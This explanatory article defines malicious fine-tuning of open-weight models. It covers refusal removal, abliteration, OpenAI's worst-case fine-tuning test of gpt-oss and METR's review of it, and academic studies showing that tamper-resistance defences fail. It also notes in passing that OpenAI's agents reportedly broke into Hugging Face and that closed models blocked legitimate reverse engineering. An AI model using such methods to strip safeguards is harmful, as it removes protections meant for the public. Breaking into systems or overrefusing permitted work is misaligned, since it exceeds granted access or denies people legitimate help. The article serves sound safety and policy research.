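# What counts as malicious fine-tuning of an open-weight AI model

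## Open weights, fine-tuning and refusals

In AI safety, malicious fine-tuning is further training that makes an AI model more dangerous, or more likely to help with something dangerous. The term comes up mostly in connection with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Researchers and companies use it in several different ways. For example, two people might download the same model and make the same change, so that it no longer declines requests about crime and their modified files are identical. One wants help with a burglary scene for a crime story, and the other wants letters to defraud pensioners. Under some definitions both have carried out malicious fine-tuning, and under others only the fraudster has. If "fine-tuning" is read strictly, the answer can also depend on the technique they used.

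### Weights

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections to these weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of various connections, and performance improves. The weights store whatever the model learned in training, from French grammar to the habit of declining certain requests. That habit is not stored in a separate file that a developer could lock.

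The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic with Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users can only send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, and OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. People who want to change a model's behaviour have little need for either, since they can train the published weights further on new data.

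### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they train it on an enormous quantity of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it usable. Much of this stage is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, often based on what human raters prefer.

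Refusals come from the same process. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard training data as a dataset that pairs harmful questions with safe answers. A model trained on enough of these pairs will also decline questions that resemble the ones in the dataset. It has to rely on resemblance because it usually has no independent evidence of a request's purpose, so it sometimes refuses legitimate requests. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this happened to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, while it was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead.

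### Why whoever holds the weights can undo it

After a developer trains a model to refuse more often, somebody else can train it to refuse less often, and nothing in the weights file prevents this. In *SDD*, a paper on defences, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) state that people who have the parameters can retrain the model with any data and towards any objective, so a defence has to be in place before release. Anyone who downloads a model also starts from a finished product and pays none of its development cost, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

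Removing refusals is also much easier than teaching a model new knowledge. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a series of experiments from 2023 onwards as evidence that safety behaviour added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse. One explanation is that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, as Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 in work quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). If refusal training is such a wrapper, the model can still do what it refuses to do, and a little further training exposes the ability again.

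Developers can also put safeguards around a model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. These work on a company's own servers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are trivial to switch off on a downloaded copy.

Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and researchers have used this to remove a closed model's protections. But a company that runs the training can inspect the data it receives and withdraw the model afterwards. Nobody can withdraw published weights, because a motivated person can find another copy even if Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub take copies down. Bengio and colleagues still consider such takedowns a significant barrier to casual misusers.

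Several groups have tried to build models that resist later tampering, meaning any change to a released model's weights or internal workings that undoes its safeguards or adds harmful capabilities, but the results so far are discouraging. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that alter a model before release so that it learns harmful tasks poorly. When they varied one element of the attack at a time, the protection dropped substantially, and in many cases the protected model relearned the harmful task nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of those experiments involved image models, so they provide less evidence about chatbots. Casper and colleagues write more generally that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at best make the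 work burdensome.

The most promising defence in this literature is filtering the pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards, so the model never learned the material. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on research needs, the resulting model is more than ten times as resistant to learning it through fine-tuning as models with defences added after pre-training. Filtering limits what the model can do if it complies with a request, but does not make it refuse.

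### Willingness and capability

Much of the confusion about malicious fine-tuning comes from treating willingness and capability as the same property. Willingness is whether a model complies with a request, and capability is how well it performs the task when it does comply. A model can refuse a task it would do expertly, or comply with a request and give a useless answer.

The fraudster in the invented case gains a lot from removing refusals, because a modern model already writes persuasive letters. But if someone wants help with a task the model does badly, removing refusals only gets them a bad answer. They also need capability training, which is fine-tuning that makes the model better at the task. This generally takes more data and expertise than removing refusals.

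A low test score can reflect a model's refusal to answer rather than a lack of capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran gpt-oss through four biology evaluations before and after additional training. On one of them, a set of long written questions, the ordinary version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score does not measure its knowledge of the subject. Scores rose after the additional training, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill in biology. The ordinary version refused few questions in the other three evaluations, so refusals could not explain low scores there.

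Wallace and colleagues also use separate terms for the two, "anti-refusal training" and "domain-specific capability training." They add that training for general science or cybersecurity skills can produce dangerous capability as a by-product. Capability training can therefore raise the risk from a model even when nobody intends harm, while refusal removal can leave the model's skills unchanged. Somebody who reads only that a model has undergone "malicious fine-tuning" cannot tell which of these happened.

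### Training and direct editing

A model's refusals can be removed without training. In a technique called abliteration, a modifier finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls this "a fine-tuning-free weight edit". Strictly, abliteration is not fine-tuning, because the model does not learn from new examples, but it is a common way to make models that their makers call uncensored. CBS News counted more than 8,000 results in a Hugging Face search for "abliterated".

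There is some evidence that abliteration changes more than a model's refusals, although makers of abliterated models advertise the edit as surgical. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Google Gemma model and an Alibaba Qwen model with their abliterated versions on a task unrelated to refusals. The models read analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted each week whether a share would rise or fall, for 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove, but the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen. All four versions followed instructions about equally well, and none could predict the market. The study is a draft by one independent researcher, and a single maker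 produced both abliterated models, so part of the effect may come from that maker's edits rather than from abliteration itself.

Authors differ on whether direct edits to a model count as fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) leaves model editing outside its framework and mentions it as a possible extension. Casper and colleagues use "tampering" as the wider term for fine-tuning and other modifications, but they give no separate figure for edited models when they report that thousands of text models "have been specifically fine-tuned to disable safeguards". Tse and colleagues list weight editing alongside fine-tuning when they discuss how people strip labels from AI-generated content, but a few lines earlier they call removing safety features in general "malicious fine-tuning". The distinction is invisible to someone using the finished model, but it could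 determine whether a rule that mentions only fine-tuning covers an abliterated model.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Most disagreements about whether something counts as malicious fine-tuning become easier to follow once the facts are split up:

1. What did the modifier change, and did they do it by training or by editing?
2. What will the changed model do, and how well can it do it?
3. What did the modifier intend?
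4. What did users then do with the model?

The novelist and the fraudster have the same answers to questions 1 and 2 but different answers to 3 and 4. Suppose the novelist publishes her fine-tuned model and the fraudster downloads it instead of making his own. Under a definition based on the modifier's intent, neither of them has done any malicious fine-tuning, because she meant no harm and he didn't modify the model. The fraud still goes ahead with the help of a fine-tuned model. This scenario is plausible because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a single modification can give many people access to a model with weakened safeguards.

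The questions also call for different evidence. Anyone with the original and modified weights can compare the files and test how each version behaves. To establish intent, an investigator has to look at what the modifier wrote, sold or advertised, because the files reveal nothing about it beyond what the choice of training data may suggest. Evidence about use is the scarcest, because a developer who has released weights cannot see who runs them or for what. Bengio and colleagues warn that after release it can be difficult to distinguish legitimate uses from malicious ones. A researcher or regulator who wants a definition that is easy to apply will therefore tend to favour questions 1 and 2, however important they think intent is.

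### Where the wording came from

The terms for malicious fine-tuning are only a few years old. In *Shadow Alignment* (October 2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues gave that name to an attack in which a small amount of training makes a safety-trained model carry out harmful tasks while staying as helpful as before on ordinary ones. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (February 2024) more broadly defined a harmful fine-tuning attack as one that aims to use a model for harm or illegal activity that safety training would otherwise prevent, whether by removing safeguards or by improving a harmful capability. The defender decides what counts as harm, which the paper describes as "a contentious issue" to define. Later that year, Huang and colleagues adopted "harmful fine-tuning" for their survey and extended it to people who unknowingly upload harmful training data.

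The word "malicious" was in use at the same time. *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, which Eric Wallace of OpenAI co-wrote, appeared in June 2024. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues used "malicious fine-tuning (MFT)" for training that deliberately steers a model towards harmfulness. They contrasted it with "benign fine-tuning", which can damage a model's safety training by accident.

OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss the following month, with Wallace as first author, and wrote in the abstract, "We introduce malicious fine-tuning (MFT)". The phrase and the abbreviation were already in use, but OpenAI added a use for MFT as a release test, in which the developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Because the developer intends no harm, this procedure would fail Chen and colleagues' test of deliberate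 steering towards harmfulness if that test is about motive, but pass it if the test is about the direction of the training.

Both strands continue in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the phrase much as OpenAI does, calling for worst-case assessments of open-weight models "under malicious fine-tuning". *A Few Steps Further* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "Defenses Against Malicious Finetuning", belongs to the academic work on attacks and defences. Tse and colleagues apply the phrase to malicious actors who remove safety features, but class the same loss of safeguards as an accident when it happens to someone training a model for an innocent purpose.

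## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss: malicious fine-tuning as a measure of worst-case capability

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated their potential for harm by sending them unsafe requests and reporting how many they refused, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3. Wallace and colleagues object that this only tests the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain before using. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, and measured how dangerous the result was.

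### The training and the imagined adversary

OpenAI used reinforcement learning for both the anti-refusal training and the domain-specific capability training. In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

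Both areas come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but OpenAI left that area out because gpt-oss was not close to the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

The test simulates an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. The simulated adversary falls a little short of the top group. But OpenAI used its best internal training methods, so in that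 respect the adversary was probably better equipped than most real ones.

A model reaches the level of concern, called "High", in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. It had judged o3, an earlier closed model, to be below High, and it used o3 as the main comparison for gpt-oss.

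### Biology

After anti-refusal training, gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its refusals therefore do not stop an adversary who can do this training, and its safety depends on how capable it is when it complies.

OpenAI measured that with four biology evaluations. The expert scores in the table come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description that accompanied the models.

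| Evaluation | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists know but rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above |
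| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much. The paper's figures come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card's figures for the release version, o3 has the highest score. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a study of who might misuse open-weight models, puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model on the same evaluation.

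SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further evaluations with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 when both could browse. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer design tasks. Summarising all of this work, OpenAI ranks the fine-tuned model above R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

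Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, so new biological skill probably accounts for the smaller share. The clearest gain from compliance was on Gryphon Free Response, which the released model refused to answer and on which the fine-tuned model outscored the experts. OpenAI also reported results for a version with anti-refusal training alone, so readers can separate the effect of compliance from the rest.

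Browsing is harder to classify. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser better, which counts as capability training, but the facts the model finds by browsing come from the web rather than its weights. Someone who gave the original model the same browser would get some of the benefit without fine-tuning.

ProtocolQA measures skill more directly, because gpt-oss never refused its questions. OpenAI found in early experiments that the model was weakest, relative to experts, at debugging laboratory procedures, and added training data for this task. The model still scored below the experts.

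OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved several ordinary biology datasets. The halving had no visible effect, since after the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an adversary would not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They acknowledge that restoring the documents removed as hazardous might produce further gains, but they did not try this.

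### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original gpt-oss never refused in these evaluations, so any improvement had to come from greater skill. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's, by three percentage points according to the model card.

OpenAI also used cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model has to chain together several steps of an attack. Every model scored 0% on these without hints. The paper implies some success with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then.

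Web access did not help either. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches and guessed, problems that had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general skills before release, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more practice on security puzzles changed little.

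OpenAI tried other ways of getting more out of the model, and none added more than four percentage points. An attacker could instead retry, but OpenAI estimates from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That could work for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the intruder.

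### How close this comes to the worst case

A test like this gives a lower bound on how capable retraining can make a model, because someone with better data or methods may get further than the tester did. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than ordinary testing does, but strictly it gives a higher lower bound.

Wallace and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of their test. Their training sets were small and patchy. For example, they included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and earlier work by others suggests that models can perform better when they delegate work to copies of themselves or to other models. An estimate like this also goes out of date, because the weights stay available while training methods and data improve.

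The scores may also overstate the danger. Most of the evaluations are written tests that use harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous process. Growing a virus requires handling living material in a laboratory, and much of that skill is difficult to write down or test on paper. The model card adds that gpt-oss only processes text, so it cannot look at an experiment that has gone wrong. Neither a high score nor a low one would therefore prove whether someone could train the model to take a novice all the way to a weapon.

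### Marginal risk and the decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. In addition to this absolute risk, the company considered marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. It gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about gpt-oss after releasing the weights.

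The comparison models were R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, usually by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and its differences from all three on Gryphon Free Response were within the noise. It clearly led all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss also led them.

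However, OpenAI did not put the three comparison models through MFT, because it lacked the capacity to retrain them. It got past their refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, and tested them without a browser. These differences favour gpt-oss in the scores and so exaggerate its marginal risk. If its lead is small even against models that haven't been through MFT, it should be no bigger against models that have, unless the training would have made them worse. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little therefore still holds. But the study cannot provide a worst-case estimate for the other three models, which might be a good deal more capable after the same training than they were in these tests.

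Wallace and colleagues also compared the models as released, without gpt-oss's browser. On most evaluations, at least one other model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

Two other companies' releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss during the evaluation, though gpt-oss itself had not changed. OpenAI had at first compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss stronger than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and OpenAI then concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

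The standard objection to basing release decisions on marginal risk is that each developer can justify a small increase over the last release, and these increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the combined risk from a series of acceptable increases has become unacceptable. They also argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers of open-weight models cannot monitor users or cut them off. OpenAI kept the same High threshold for gpt-oss but applied it to the fine-tuned version, which partly addresses that argument.

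How much the test influenced the release is a little unclear. In the August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. The new sentence doesn't mention the company's decision.

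### Where the malice is

OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights, and the word "malicious" describes only the adversary whom the training simulates.

The paper's definition doesn't require even that adversary. It depends on what the model can do after training, so it covers dangerous capability that arises as a by-product of harmless training. Under this definition, a university group that fine-tunes gpt-oss to help its students find mistakes in laboratory procedures could accidentally carry out the second kind of malicious fine-tuning.

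Anti-refusal training raises a different problem, because OpenAI routinely does it too. In the model card, OpenAI calls it "helpful-only training" and says it has used the same process on other recent models to make versions for in-house testing that comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues also cite published "uncensored" models as examples of the threat, including R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity released openly under its own name. Anti-refusal training can still be harmful, but its use alone does not reveal the trainer's motives.

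OpenAI's terms are also inconsistent. The model card mostly uses "adversarial" fine-tuning and once, in an appendix, "naughtification". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes OpenAI as having assessed the models' "tamper resistance", which is misleading because fine-tuning removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals. The models passed because of the capabilities they still lacked afterwards.

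The test also doesn't show what people have done with gpt-oss since its release. It covers what changed in the model and what the changed model can do, for one hypothetical modifier with a large budget. Finding out how many people retrain the model, for what purposes, and what their users then do would require quite different evidence. A person who only wants a model that writes fraudulent letters would not need a seven-figure biology programme, and their version would not look much like OpenAI's.

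### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outsiders to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. None of them repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run the experiments, so it was more productive for outsiders to check the methods and evidence. The explanation is reasonable, but OpenAI remains the only source for the main results, apart from the evaluations that SecureBio helped to run.

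According to METR (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers at first saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini, so they based their advice on a trial run with a different model. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

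METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time on which o3 had not beaten the expert scores. If a model beat the experts there too, OpenAI might have had to classify it as High. In response, OpenAI switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the old one had overestimated performance, and trained gpt-oss on more material of that type. It also reported how many failures were refusals and stated what resources it assumed the adversary had. METR counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented.

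The remaining recommendation was to clarify the criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR considers it only partially addressed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that includes evaluation results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. OpenAI nevertheless lists this recommendation among those it implemented.

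The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below experts on ProtocolQA, but outsiders cannot tell what score would have led OpenAI to hold the model back, or whether any single score would have. This is a serious gap in a test meant to support a yes-or-no decision.

METR writes that OpenAI reports having incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations METR made, but the rows of METR's own table add up to 8 (5 on drawing out capabilities, 2 on additional evaluations, none on mitigations and 1 on other information). OpenAI may have counted the partially addressed recommendation as done. The 9 could also come from a mix-up with the model card's combined count for all reviewers, which shows that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

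METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed from its discussion of the thresholds a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The biology start-up

OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary, whether they increased the model's dangerous capabilities on purpose or by accident. This is the review's most important limit for the question of what counts as malicious fine-tuning. METR notes it in a footnote and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

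Suppose the start-up wants a model that helps its scientists debug experiments. It may own laboratory data that OpenAI never had, and it has a commercial reason to spend heavily on the skill where gpt-oss fell furthest short of experts. It means no harm, and it publishes the improved model to attract customers or collaborators. Somebody else then downloads the model, removes any remaining refusals, and asks it for help with a pathogen. This second person needs hardly any money or expertise, because removing refusals is easy compared with improving the model.

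Under Wallace and colleagues' definition, the start-up has carried out malicious fine-tuning, because dangerous capability as a by-product is enough. Yet their test did not estimate how dangerous a model such a company could produce. A definition that requires bad intent would exclude the start-up's work and count only the removal of refusals, which added no biological skill. Neither definition lets a regulator identify both the step that made the model dangerous and who was at fault.

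The example also shows a weakness in estimating risk from one adversary at a time. Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between their four groups matters more than any single group. They have in mind a well-equipped team that removes safeguards for ordinary users, but the same reasoning applies to a team that adds skill.

### Comparable tests by other developers

OpenAI hoped that its approach would guide other developers, and their responses have varied. Seven weeks after the gpt-oss release, Meta released Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and analysing software. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and Meta released it on that basis. Like OpenAI, Meta argued from marginal risk, but it left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment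 because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta described such fine-tuning as something to explore in future.

That assumption is hard to defend for a model anyone can download, because one expert can publish a modified version for everyone else. The omission may have mattered less in practice, because an attacker would have little reason to start with Meta's model if stronger open-weight models were already available and just as easy to retrain. But Meta could not be confident of that without knowing how its own model responded to retraining.

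OpenAI's next open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, classify content according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI published baseline safety evaluations comparing them with the original gpt-oss models. This approach is closer to the older practice of testing a model as released.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Hugging Face recommends it for local use and for "just hacking around", so people are likely to modify it. Testing only the released version would therefore reveal little about the worst they could do with it.

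The strongest endorsement of OpenAI's approach comes from a risk framework that Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They class it as a simulated tampering attack, a category that also covers direct edits to the weights and changes to a model's internal activity while it runs. Their test would therefore include abliteration, whereas OpenAI's consisted of training. Their account of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 mainly describes staged access, which gives a developer time to run a worst-case test but does not replace one. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

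Researchers have also applied the term to models that do not chat. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences. Some developers of these models leave dangerous data out of pre-training, and the study uses "malicious fine-tuning" for attempts to train the missing capability back in. It found that adversaries may be able to recover the capability despite the filtering. Because these models have no refusals to remove, malicious fine-tuning in this study means only capability training.

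## Academic studies: harmful answers as the test, with or without bad intent

Most academic work on malicious fine-tuning of chatbots studies a model's willingness to answer harmful requests rather than its capability. Researchers take a model that refuses such requests, train it on examples of harmful answers, and check whether it starts to comply. In *A Few Steps Further*, their May 2026 paper on safeguards meant to survive such training, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model also keeps its general capability. If the model stops refusing but becomes incoherent, the attack has failed.

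### Harmful loss and capability loss

Zloczower and colleagues express the two conditions as two numbers, called losses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is low if it assigned high probabilities to the tokens in the text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.7 and 1% gives about 4.6.

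Harmful loss is the average loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) = \text{average of } -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is an answer that fulfils it, $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$. Capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the same kind of average on tasks that measure general ability. The attacker starts with the released weights and looks for new ones with a much lower $\mathcal{L}_h$ and about the same $\mathcal{L}_c$.

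Suppose three people modify the same open-weight model, with these invented results:

| Model | Training data | Harmful loss | Capability loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A | Answers to criminal requests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | The same answers, but on a copy with a built-in defence | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | A retailer's customer-service transcripts | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Model A is what the attacker wants. Model B fits the harmful answers as well as model A does, but it can no longer hold a conversation or answer simple questions, so the attack on it has failed. Model C, which nobody attacked, learned from the retailer's transcripts to say yes to customers, and it now complies with some requests it used to refuse. It is also slightly better at ordinary tasks than before.

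C's two losses have moved in the same direction as A's, but less. C falls outside the definition because of the word "attacker". Zloczower and colleagues also set no cut-off for how far either loss has to move, so there is no particular point at which C would start to count.

The capability condition suits some harms better than others. Helping with a complicated fraud takes a competent model, but B could probably write enough abuse to flood a person's inbox.

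### Blocking the attack or spoiling the result

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen published defences into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to keep harmful loss high however the attacker trains the model. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful loss fall but raises capability loss at the same time, so the attacker ends up with model B instead of model A.

Several defences of both kinds rely on a simulated attack. While the developer is still training the model to be safe, it works out what the weights would become after a short burst of harmful training. It then adds a penalty that depends on those hypothetical weights, $\theta'$:

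$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

The first term is the usual loss for safety training, which is low if the model refuses harmful requests and answers other requests well. $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In Booster, an anchoring method, the penalty grows as the simulated attack makes more progress on harmful answers. In CTRAP, a self-destructing method, the penalty is large if the model still works after the simulated attack, so training pushes the model towards answering ordinary conversation with an error token if it is attacked.

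SDD, which Chen and colleagues proposed, gets a similar effect without a simulation. The developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. An attacker who trains this behavior away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen methods protect the model only against a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights slightly or trains briefly, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training can get past whatever the developer planned for.

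They tested this on four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They applied six defences separately to each model and attacked every combination with three versions of the same harmful training, for 72 runs in total. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the harmful training than at release, and the score rose by 0.372 on average.

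Some defenses failed almost completely. After the strongest version of the attack, the six defended copies of Llama-3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended copy. On Llama-2, the score with an anchoring method called Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's capability improved.

However, the count of 72 out of 72 leaves out capability, which is half of the paper's own definition. It also includes a run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.022. In some runs, the attack also made the model much less capable. When Qwen3 had a defence called VAA, the strongest attack left it with a harmfulness of 0.241, but its average accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing achieves with four options. VAA is an anchoring method, so it wasn't designed to ruin the model, but this attacker still ended up with something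 close to model B.

VAA also produced the one clear exception, on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 in any version of the attack. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored 42.5% on the ordinary questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA would have withstood an even longer attack.

The experiment has other limits. The models are small, Llama-2 and Zephyr date from 2023, and the researchers ran each combination only once, with harmful examples from a single dataset. But the general result agrees with earlier work. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result they know of from other teams' tests is resistance to several hundred training updates.

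### What the grader counts as harm

In the 72 runs, StrongREJECT graded answers to 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful requests sorted into categories. Other studies use their own questions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, based theirs on the prohibited uses listed in Meta's Llama 2 policy and OpenAI's usage policy. They wrote or collected 30 requests for each of 11 categories, 330 in all. The categories include malware, fraud and economic harm, but also political campaigning, which is legal but counts as harm in this test because a company's terms prohibited it.

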